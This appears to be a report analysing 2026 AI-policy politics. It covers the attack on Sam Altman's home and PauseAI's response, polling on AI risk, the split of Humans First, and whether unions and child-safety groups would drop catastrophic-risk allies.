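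Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described his connection to the group. He had joined its public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and had not joined its campaigns or attended its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped when the group realized that investigators might need them.

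PauseAI had an obvious interest in playing down the connection, but its openness about the deleted messages makes its account more believable. Reporters found that in December 2025 he had written on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". They also reported that, in a separate exchange with podcast hosts, he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. Many peaceful campaigners could have written the December message, though it looks sinister after the attack.

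Moreno-Gama had also joined the forum of Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies' offices. Stop AI said he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him it would, he stopped posting. This was several months before the attack.

Stop AI's history made its position more awkward. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had belonged to PauseAI until Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, forced them out because they wanted to commit civil disobedience. Stop AI later removed both men too, citing "provocative statements regarding violence". In November 2025, OpenAI had told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. He was still missing in April.

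Elmore expelled these people for their conduct rather than to satisfy an opponent, since she acted before Stop AI existed. In 2026, the expulsions also gave her a better answer when reporters asked about a firebombing, because she could point out that PauseAI had removed people for proposing illegal protest long before then.

Duffy reports that mainstream AI safety groups quickly distanced themselves from the attack. The Future of Life Institute could have become a target too, because it funds PauseAI and its 2023 open letter inspired PauseAI's name. But the suspect could be linked to the institute only through PauseAI's chat server, which anyone could join, and the institute's grant to PauseAI. Goffman's view that stigma weakens as it spreads should apply to a link this indirect.

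### Blaming the wider movement

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the AI Panic newsletter, blamed the movement's language. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocated violence but was "raising the stakes about doom", and that talk of imminent extinction could radicalize young, anxious followers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some critiques of AI were "not necessarily responsible" and that spreading such ideas had consequences.

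Weiss-Blatt's argument is partly plausible. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may think violence is justified, and groups that use this language should consider that. But one suspect with a reported mental illness is weak evidence that the language caused the attack. Her standard would also make it difficult to warn honestly about any deadly danger. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cautioned against conflating groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force.

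PauseAI replied that peaceful organizations give frightened people something useful to do, and that desperate people would act alone without them. That claim is equally hard to prove, and the suspect, if the charges are true, attacked despite having access to such an organization.

Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full. Neither Goldman nor Duffy reports that any ally broke with PauseAI, but both wrote within about a week of the attack, too soon to notice allies quietly distancing themselves.

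### Polls before and after September

If the administration meant to convince Americans that AI was safe, it had to persuade a public that was already worried. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity: 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who had voted for Trump. Overall, 48% supported a pause in development, while 31% wanted it to continue.

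The 63% figure cannot show that fear of AI grew after the campaign against EA began, although Forlini cites it as a sign of that. The pollsters interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, so they started before Trump's remarks and finished just as the Defense Department's first post was making news. The figure is better evidence of what people thought before the campaign. A later poll of the same size would need to differ by about three points before the change was clearly more than chance.

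Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the opposite, little changed from a poll published on 30 March. The attack on Altman's home and the start of the campaign against EA both happened between the two polls, and neither seems to have made people noticeably more comfortable with AI. But AI agents also hacked companies during that time, and the new fear this caused could have hidden a small success for the campaign.

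Other poll answers from late September and October were similarly unfavorable to the administration. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

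The polls also give allies a reason to work together. In the same survey, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most people therefore do not treat extinction and jobs as competing concerns. They may still disagree with catastrophic-risk groups about the remedy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which is less than PauseAI demands.

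These results are all about AI, so they would not show a collapse in the reputation of effective altruism (EA). Public concern about AI could stay high even if that happened. Futrelle thinks the vast majority of Americans have never heard of EA. If he is right, the campaign may have given many people their first impression of it.

### Elections, officials and allies

The November 2026 midterms provide another rough test of the attacks' effect. By Gage's count, super PACs that favored AI regulation outspent those on the industry's side, so the attacks evidently had not cut off their funding. But Anthropic was a very large donor to the campaign for regulation, so the total is weak evidence about whether the attacks scared off smaller donors. Wins and losses would be even harder to interpret as a judgment on EA, because voters choose candidates for many reasons, and where AI did feature in major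 races, the argument was often about data centers.

Officials' opinions can matter more than national poll results. Some people in the White House had disliked Anthropic for months before the memo. When Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president, one of them told Curi and Caputo. The campaign may have mostly expressed hostility that already existed.

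Not all members of Congress followed the White House. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called on the government to "pump the brakes" until it had rules in place, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Forlini reports a worry that the attacks could destroy the common ground between the parties on AI. Destroying it would be a greater success for the administration than moving a poll by a few points, since Congress can fail to pass a law that most voters want. Groups from left and right were still cooperating that September, when they made their joint appeal to the White House over its AI security framework.

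The source of an attack probably matters as much to allied organizations as its content. In Hungary, George Soros's endorsement of a policy raised support for it among people who opposed the government that had attacked him. Trump's hostility could likewise make EA more acceptable to some Democrats, or make it embarrassing for a progressive group to drop an EA-funded partner just after he attacks it. Critical articles in Jacobin and The Nation offer no such protection, because they appear in publications progressive readers already trust and give those readers a reason to break with EA that does not sound like giving in to Trump.

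The clearest distancing so far is from the EA name. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. It presents this partly as a way to build larger political alliances. Anthropic had also been distancing itself from the movement. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother has insisted in interviews that he is not a member. A year later, the person who wrote the White House memo named both of them anyway.

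## Was Humans First split by attacks on its origins?

In March 2026, a White House adviser attacked Humans First, a small group of liberals and conservatives that campaigned against the power of AI companies. The adviser's grounds were much the same as those of the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism six months later. A month after the attack, Humans First became a conservative group, and its liberals began to form a separate one. The attack probably hastened the split, but the evidence that it caused the split is thin. Humans First was also one organization with two wings rather than a coalition of separate groups, so its split is similar to a coalition dropping a partner but not an example of it.

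### How the group began

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* is the fullest account of the Humans First case. The idea for the group came partly from Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast. Allen told Transformer that talks about creating it began in summer 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). He thought CAIS's warnings of ruin were exaggerated, but compelling enough to start a social movement.

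In January 2026, Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California. People at CAIS had been asking who could lead the group's conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer, another Tea Party veteran. Kremer had helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but she took no part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the liberal half.

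The founders meant Humans First to be broad. An early job advertisement, *Campaign and Strategy Director*, described a "bipartisan social movement" and made keeping its appeal broad one of the director's duties. It also listed access to AI safety researchers as a benefit, so the founders did not hide that connection from applicants.

Humans First launched publicly in March. Its main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their biggest investors, according to Spitfire News. Anthropic was on the list, which counts against the idea that effective altruists set up the group to help that company.

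### The attack and the split

One Tuesday evening that month, 50 to 75 people met in a Manhattan church to discuss AI. Half an hour after the meeting began, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an essay about Humans First on X and called the group "a censorship power play". His post got more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Elon Musk shared the post and called the essay "troubling".

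Jordan Schachtel argued in the essay that effective altruists at CAIS had built the group to sell AI regulation to conservatives and had recruited Allen for his credentials. Allen told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." CAIS wrote on X that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better.

Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organizers, told NBC News that CAIS had incubated Humans First and given it an initial loan, which the group would repay from donations. Organizers also told Spitfire News about CAIS's role when its reporter asked who funded them. They answered straightforwardly, but Schachtel had already published his own version of the group's origins.

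A month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an "America First AI policy", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Kremer became its chair. The liberals were to leave and form a separate organization. Allen left too, because he objected to the division. He told Transformer that nonpartisanship might be a "pipe dream" but suggested that he was still willing to pursue it.

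### Two explanations

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that a joint group was a great idea in theory, but "in reality, it just wasn't going to work". She said the left and right use different words and organize in completely different ways. She also told Transformer that a movement's leaders need their followers' trust, and that official ties between partisan groups can make that trust hard to earn.

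The liberals gave a compatible reason when they advertised for staff. In *Virginia Organizer*, they told applicants Humans First had concluded that having two organizations, one for each side, was the fastest path to federal legislation.

Transformer offers a different explanation, reporting that criticism of the group's ties to effective altruism and the technology industry "seems to have played a significant role" in the change. There were few critics, and most made their case on X or in private conversations in Washington. But some, including Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, had influence with Trump.

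Transformer quotes no one involved who says the criticism was the reason. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose grants to CAIS are part of the dispute. Transformer discloses this, and its conclusion does not obviously make the funder look good, but confirmation from someone without that connection would help a lot. The Washington Examiner also reports doubts about Kremer's explanation but does not establish another.

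The two explanations overlap. If Kremer's followers distrust her for having liberal colleagues, those colleagues are a liability even if no one in the White House mentions them. Sacks's post would have increased that liability by making millions of people aware of them.

### Timing, statements and later conduct

The break came a month after Sacks's post, which fits the pressure explanation. But Humans First had been public for only a few weeks when he wrote it, so any trouble from simply working together would have appeared at about the same time.

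There were some signs of trouble. In Florida, Kremer led a group to the House speaker's office to demand a vote on Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would require children to have a parent's permission for an account with a companion chatbot. Some opponents of the bill object to age checks and digital IDs. In Manhattan, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they were worried about mass surveillance, and the organizers mentioned the Florida bill only briefly. All three speakers had left-wing backgrounds, while Allen sat in a back corner.

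So the two wings were already talking to different audiences in different ways, which makes Kremer's explanation both more believable and less complete. According to Transformer, the new arrangement differs little in practice from the old one, which had two partisan halves in one organization. If Kremer could already address conservatives in her own language, the formal split mainly meant that she no longer had to explain her liberal colleagues. That suggests a concern for reputation, though not necessarily a response to criticism of effective altruism.

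Neither half changed its demands much, so a disagreement over AI policy probably didn't cause the split. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May, Humans First organized a letter in which more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked Trump to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI models before their release. The liberals still wanted to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Such stable demands would usually suggest that pressure caused the split, but Kremer's explanation also predicts them.

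The loan is better evidence, and it counts somewhat against the view that pressure caused the split. Schachtel's main complaint was about CAIS and its donors, not McCoy. If Humans First had mainly wanted to answer that complaint, repaying CAIS would have helped more than parting with its liberals. But it may not have had the money. Its critics also treat effective altruism as a left-wing movement, so removing the liberals may have seemed to answer both complaints.

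Humans in Control, a separate group, gives some idea of whether left and right can share an organization. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, the same month that Zhang and Agarwal incorporated Humans First, and it was still working across party lines after a change of director in August. Its leaders admit in *Announcing Humans in Control* that they have more work to do to build a politically diverse team, so the group may be a weak test of Kremer's claim. Kremer has appeared beside union leaders, which suggests that she objects more to sharing an organization with the left than to being seen with it.

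The most likely account combines the two explanations. A pro-Trump organizer had reasons to want her own group anyway, the attack made those reasons more urgent, and an organization already built in two halves was easy to divide. This judgment could change if evidence showed who made the decision, or whether anyone had proposed separate organizations before Sacks's post. A February email proposing them would support Kremer's account, while a late March email citing Schachtel's essay would support Transformer's.

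### Why the criticism continued

After the split, Humans First turned to data centers. In June it announced a national day of protest for 18 July, with rallies in at least 13 locations, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026) reported that by 18 July, opponents of data centers were planning protests in at least 125 locations. Humans First let local groups sign up to hold their own events, so the number of protests is better evidence of anger at data centers than of the organization's size.

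The new label did not persuade conservative critics. In June, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* cited the March NBC News story and attacked the group for having organizers from the climate movement and the Harris campaign. It also described the group's claim to be nonpartisan as a retreat from its "America First" position, but the nonpartisan claim came first. Berrien's newer evidence came from Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, who had noticed in the group's privacy policy that it used Action Network, an organizing platform for progressive causes. Curtis (2026) made a similar charge in July in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*.

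By August, conservative outlets were disavowing the group, and one person familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had access to the White House or influence there (Axios, *AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). According to Transformer, the change may even have inflamed the criticism.

One reason is that the split could not change who had founded the group. Even reporters who were not hostile to Humans First kept mentioning its origins. A New York Times story from May, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, describes Kremer's group as conservative and says in the next sentence that it came out of CAIS, "which has had effective altruism ties". For Humans First, q, the chance in the stay-or-leave rule that an attack still works after a break, was evidently high.

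The change in appearance also gave a new argument to critics who had said the group was a left-wing project in disguise. "You can change the wrapper on a product," Schachtel wrote, but not the ideology of an authentic movement. A group that had been openly conservative from the start, or one that had stayed mixed, would have been less exposed to this charge.

Most important, many of the critics disliked what Humans First wanted. Sacks and Andreessen favored light regulation, while the group was still asking for mandatory approval of new models. It then protested against data centers that Trump supported. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, hardly needed to mention effective altruism to attack the group. He compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. Her role on 6 January, which had made her loyalty to Trump hard to question, was now a liability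 with conservatives who preferred free markets to populism.

Humans First also could not control who came to its events. Liberals with anti-Trump signs turned up at the July protests, and critics held that against the group too. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, answered that the MAGA movement had been built partly by converting people. At the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter met Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Few of them knew more about Humans First than its name. The local organizer, Renee Spaziani, had received emails from progressives worried about the group's conservative ties, so the group also lost some trust on the left because of its new label.

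The Kenilworth protest is a good reason to doubt the charge that the protests were fake. More than 30 people came out in heavy rain and wildfire smoke to oppose a data center in their area. The charge is stronger against the national organization, which was set up by two employees of a research center and started with borrowed money.

### The loan and the liberals

As of August, Humans First had not repaid its loan from CAIS, Kremer told Transformer. She said the group would step up its fundraising over the next several months to repay it. She declined to say how large the loan was, and the group did not answer a question about other funders.

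Kremer had told the Washington Examiner in May that the group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz and that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, so "several years" overstates the gap. Nobody has shown that the loan came out of those grants. But the critics are entitled to ask how much Humans First owes and to whom, and the group would lose little by answering.

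The break was therefore only partial. The conservatives parted with the liberals, who had lent them nothing, but kept a financial tie to the catastrophic-risk group that had lent to them. Kremer did distance herself verbally from effective altruism, saying in the summer that she had not known what it was until a couple of months earlier.

The liberals had not fully left either, since applicants for the Virginia job had to write to a Humans First email address. The new organization also advertised for an organizer in Michigan (*Michigan Organizer*) and for an executive director at up to $300,000 a year, with applications for the director job due by 3 June (*Executive Director*). By August, McCoy had left, the separation was still under way, and neither half had announced an executive director.

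An unnamed AI advocacy group that advertised for an *Organizing Director* is probably the same organization. It planned to launch in late summer 2026, and its three aims closely match those in the Virginia advertisement: an economy that works for more than "Big AI", protection of essential freedoms, and a stop to AI that could threaten human existence. This is an inference, because the group's advertisement does not mention Humans First.

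Kremer's half spent September touring states with close midterm races by bus to campaign against data centers. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, noted that the tour caused a problem for Republican candidates because Kremer sits on their party's national committee. The tour had reached Utah by the end of the month, according to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*.

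The liberals told applicants that they were "well-funded" but did not name their backers. They expected their Virginia organizer to work from inside other organizations, probably including a union local. A union that lets an outsider recruit among its members will want to know who pays her.

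## Would labor unions drop catastrophic-risk groups?

Several large American unions kept working with a catastrophic-risk group in 2026 while opponents attacked the group's allies. If unions do leave, they are more likely to do so over jobs than over attacks, because a pause in AI development could take work from the people who build data centers. The evidence for this is thin, mainly because no union has yet clearly left for either reason.

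### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel to agree on principles for AI. Union representatives attended alongside church leaders and conservative academics. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that attendees did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. The host, the Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry.

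The event's web page, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), includes biographies of a policy manager at the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the head of PauseAI US and two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A biography does not prove someone attended, but the unions had a good chance to learn that some of the other guests wanted to halt advanced AI. The page also lists a Future of Life employee whose job is labor outreach.

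Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), could not attend but helped draft the declaration. She told Nguyen that the teachers could have pushed lawmakers on child safety by themselves, but could exert only so much pressure. Lawmakers would be more nervous, she said, if the teachers joined with other unions, religious organizations and some conservatives. In the rule for staying or leaving, v is therefore large, and much of it comes from partners the union would not normally have.

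The institute published the declaration on 4 March. Hardin (2026) named the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute among the declaration's supporters in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Nguyen's article at first listed the AFL-CIO itself, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, but was corrected because the Tech Institute is a separate entity. The signature page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), later showed that 313 organizations had signed.

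The declaration has 33 principles. Some directly concern workers: AI's economic benefits should be shared broadly, and decisions about its role in transforming work need democratic support. Others would require labels on AI-generated content or criminal penalties for some executives. The principle closest to the aims of catastrophic-risk groups would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

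Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and the version on the event's web page does not mention data centers. The teachers could therefore sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* notes that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. It also cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers focused on AI safety, which found that the public worries less about existential risk from AI than about job losses.

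That spring, the Future of Life Institute also signed a letter that labor had organized. The letter, published in Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), asked for federal rules on AI at work that states could strengthen. The AFL-CIO itself signed this one, along with the AFT and unions of service, communications and public employees. So did Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress, and the page recorded the addition on 7 May, less than four weeks after the attack on Sam Altman's home. The organizers could have left the list unchanged if they had feared an association with the institute, which is PauseAI's largest funder.

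### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September, the Future of Life Institute held an all-day event in Washington to press Congress to act faster on AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The speakers included AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, Weingarten and SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland. Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer, the chair of Humans First, also spoke.

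The speakers agreed more about the problem than the remedy. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology. Sanders was about to introduce a bill that went further than the declaration. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Sanders) says the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

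Shuler's speech tied the AFL-CIO more visibly to the institute than the Tech Institute's signature had in March. President Trump had called the danger from AI a hoax the day before, but the unions' attendance probably took less courage than that timing suggests. The speakers had presumably agreed to come well before his remark, and canceling overnight would also have attracted attention.

Criticism came from the socialist left. *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) called Bannon a fascist and accused Sanders and the union leaders of legitimizing the far right. It also attacked the institute's funding, citing $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and about $665 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, in 2021. Its best point is that speakers denounced oligarchs at an event whose organizer got much of its money from billionaires.

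The site is hostile to union leaders in general and calls them a bureaucracy, so it had little influence over them. Its article also suggests that catastrophic-risk groups may not be the most embarrassing partners for a union in this alliance, since many union members know who Bannon is but have never heard of the Future of Life Institute.

Reports on the declaration and the assembly describe no union withdrawing and no public campaign by members to make one withdraw. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) surveyed labor's disputes over AI six weeks after the assembly and mentioned no quarrel about catastrophic-risk groups. Such reports could easily miss a union quietly distancing itself from these groups.

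The unions were also less involved in planning the next stage. The assembly launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations and coordinates policy work and messaging. Its five co-founders come from technology, philanthropy and advocacy, and no union sits on its steering committee. Union leaders have mostly lent their names and given speeches, so they could easily leave.

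### Work for some unions, replacement for others

The AFL-CIO represents nearly 15 million workers in 63 unions, according to SHRM's *AFL-CIO Launches Workers First Initiative on AI*. Some of these workers already have more work because of AI, while others expect it to replace them.

Data centers have brought the building trades a lot of work. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was down nearly 8% from a year earlier. In Northern Virginia, a local of the electrical workers' union got many more hours for its members and took on hundreds of apprentices.

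AI companies have turned this shared interest into formal agreements. In March 2026, the month the declaration came out, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI. An agreement on building a data center campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle followed in April. According to Bomey, the electrical workers' and plumbers' unions later partnered with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data center construction.

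Other unions want to stop data center construction. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause it until federal safeguards exist. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants among the bill's supporters. Tyler Turner, the president of an office workers' union, has argued that all of labor should oppose data centers because of the technology they make possible. He was responding to a Virginia electricians' union official who had defended data centers in *The New York Times*.

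Many unions fall between these positions and ask for rules on how employers use AI. The Teamsters want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. The AFL-CIO is pushing state legislatures to restrict workplace surveillance and the use of AI to make health care decisions without human oversight. In an AFL-CIO press release, the head of California's labor federation promised to stand up to companies whose AI systems harm workers "without accountability". None of these demands would require anyone to stop developing AI.

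A single union can combine many commitments. The AFT helped write the declaration, and it also trains teachers to use AI in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Weingarten appeared at an event where Sanders presented his moratorium, but later said her union did not support a national one.

In September, Weingarten and Teamsters president Sean O'Brien both endorsed the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would tax large technology companies to pay for job training and a stronger safety net. Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects their statements. A long pause might protect the same workers, but it could reduce the profits that the tax depends on. A union leader can reasonably support both the tax and the declaration, though that may become harder if Congress seriously considers a pause.

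### The permitting bill

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) made the division among unions public. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November. On 30 November, protesters opposed it at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. The House approved it the next day by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor, and sent it to Trump, who had promised to sign it.

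The bill is mostly about permits for energy projects. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, explains that it speeds up permits for power lines, solar farms, gas pipelines and similar projects, narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes it harder for an administration to revoke permits. Blum still considers it a data center bill, because a lack of power is the biggest obstacle to getting AI infrastructure running.

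The legislation also addresses concerns about electricity bills. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that federal regulators would have to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, estimated that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over a decade, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (AI Now Institute, 2026) called these protections "token" and the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry.

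The building trades strongly supported the bill. The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers celebrated new opportunities for skilled workers in its press release, *Boilermakers Union applauds passage of Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). National Nurses United, the National Education Association and several public employees' unions opposed it, according to Johnson's *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (2026). Johnson, who writes a climate blog and also opposed the bill, says it threatened tens of thousands of federal jobs.

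Two smaller unions explained their opposition in letters to the House. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU, 2026), which represents more than 40,000 workers, accepted that permits should be efficient but objected to weaker environmental reviews and to data centers on public land. It noted that the bill lacked a proposed amendment to keep data centers off national forests. The 50,000-member Association of Flight Attendants focused on political power. Its president, Sara Nelson, wrote that the bill's biggest supporters included "the fossil fuel industry, the AI lobby, and the president", and asked the House to pass a stronger bill the following year.

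Neither letter mentions superintelligence or human extinction. Disagreements over construction jobs, federal jobs, the environment and local control were enough to divide the unions without an attack on a catastrophic-risk group. Even unions that oppose data centers do so largely for their own reasons, so they could lose interest in an alliance with the Future of Life Institute if they got better protection for workers and communities.

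### The Laborers and the Keystone XL pipeline

Labor has broken with allies over construction jobs before. The United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club founded the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006 to bring unions and environmental groups together. The alliance included the Laborers' International Union of North America, whose members expected to help build Keystone XL, a pipeline to carry oil from Canada into the United States. The alliance's environmental groups opposed the pipeline because of its effect on the climate.

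In January 2012, President Obama rejected the pipeline, and several other unions in the alliance joined environmental groups in supporting his decision. The Laborers left the alliance within days. Their president, Terry O'Sullivan, called the environmental groups "job killers" and was at least as angry with the unions that had sided with them.

The Laborers left because their allies wanted to prevent work that their members hoped to do, not because opponents had made a partner embarrassing. The Sierra Club's views on oil had not suddenly changed, but a general disagreement had begun to deprive the Laborers of specific jobs. The alliance survived without them because other unions had less to lose from the decision.

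The equivalent in AI would be a pause that stopped a data center union members were working on or expected to work on. Catastrophic-risk groups differ in how close their demands come to this. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence but leave companies free to build data centers for other uses, while PauseAI wants to halt development of the most advanced AI. A pause would not necessarily stop all construction, because companies also need data centers to run existing models. But if investors expected fewer new models, they would probably order fewer buildings.

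The precedent is also less direct because the building trades were not among the supporters that the Future of Life Institute named when it released the declaration, so they may have no alliance to leave. But they belong to the AFL-CIO alongside unions that do have one. If they wanted the federation to keep away from the institute, they could complain to Shuler, who would have to weigh a partner she meets at conferences against her own member unions.

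### Attacks or jobs?

The rule for staying or leaving can include both explanations. An attack on the partner raises p × c, the expected loss from the attack, and a threat to jobs adds another term. Let L be what the union's members would lose if the partner got its pause, and let k be how much the union's support raises the chance of a pause. The union should then stay while

v + d > p × c + m + k × L

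Suppose that, without the new term, a construction union would favor staying by one point, as the patients' charity did at first. If L, the union's loss from a pause, were 100 points, the union would leave if its support made a pause more than one percentage point likelier. For a union whose members expect AI to replace them, L is negative because a pause would protect their jobs, so the demand for a pause is a reason to stay.

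If attacks drive unions away, the unions that signed the declaration should have become less visible after opponents began attacking its supporters. If jobs matter more, unions should divide according to how AI affects their members' work, whether or not anyone attacks their partners.

The record fits the second prediction better. After David Sacks attacked Humans First in March and someone firebombed Altman's home in April, unions accepted the Future of Life Institute on a joint letter and then sent more senior people to its assembly. The building trades fought moratoriums alongside OpenAI, while nurses and flight attendants supported one. Jobs don't fully explain the unions' positions, since the American Federation of Teachers doesn't represent construction workers and still opposes a national moratorium. Its partnership with AI companies may be part of the reason, or it may want to avoid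 a fight with other unions.

Most of this evidence is indirect, because it concerns data centers rather than relations with catastrophic-risk groups. The unions' partner, the Future of Life Institute, has also avoided the worst of the attacks. The Trump administration aimed its campaign at effective altruism and Anthropic, while the institute's largest gift came from Buterin. The campaign had barely begun when the assembly met, so the unions' presence there is weak evidence of how they would behave after months of hostile coverage.

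The number of unions is also very small. If each of the three labor bodies that Hardin named had a one-in-three chance of leaving under attack, independently of the others, the chance that all three would stay is (2/3)³, or about 30%. Attacks could therefore seriously endanger the alliance even if all three had stayed.

A union could also drop a group over a threat to jobs but cite the attack as its reason. A construction union that wanted to protect its members' work might tell reporters that it objected to the institute's billionaires, because that sounds less selfish. Looking at the union's other partners is one way to check such an explanation. The electrical workers and plumbers would have trouble making that objection convincingly while they campaign alongside OpenAI and Blackstone.

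## Would child-safety groups drop catastrophic-risk groups?

Child-safety groups don't share the building trades' main reason to avoid catastrophic-risk groups, which is that a pause in AI development would eliminate construction jobs. They are more likely to worry about who pays for a campaign. In spring 2026, two organizations resigned from a child-safety coalition after learning that OpenAI was behind it. It is less clear that such groups would leave a partner over funding from effective altruists. Fairplay, for example, issued a joint statement with Encode after OpenAI had questioned who funded Encode.

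### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media co-sponsored a California bill to protect children from AI chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while the Common Sense version also banned children from accessing certain AI systems.

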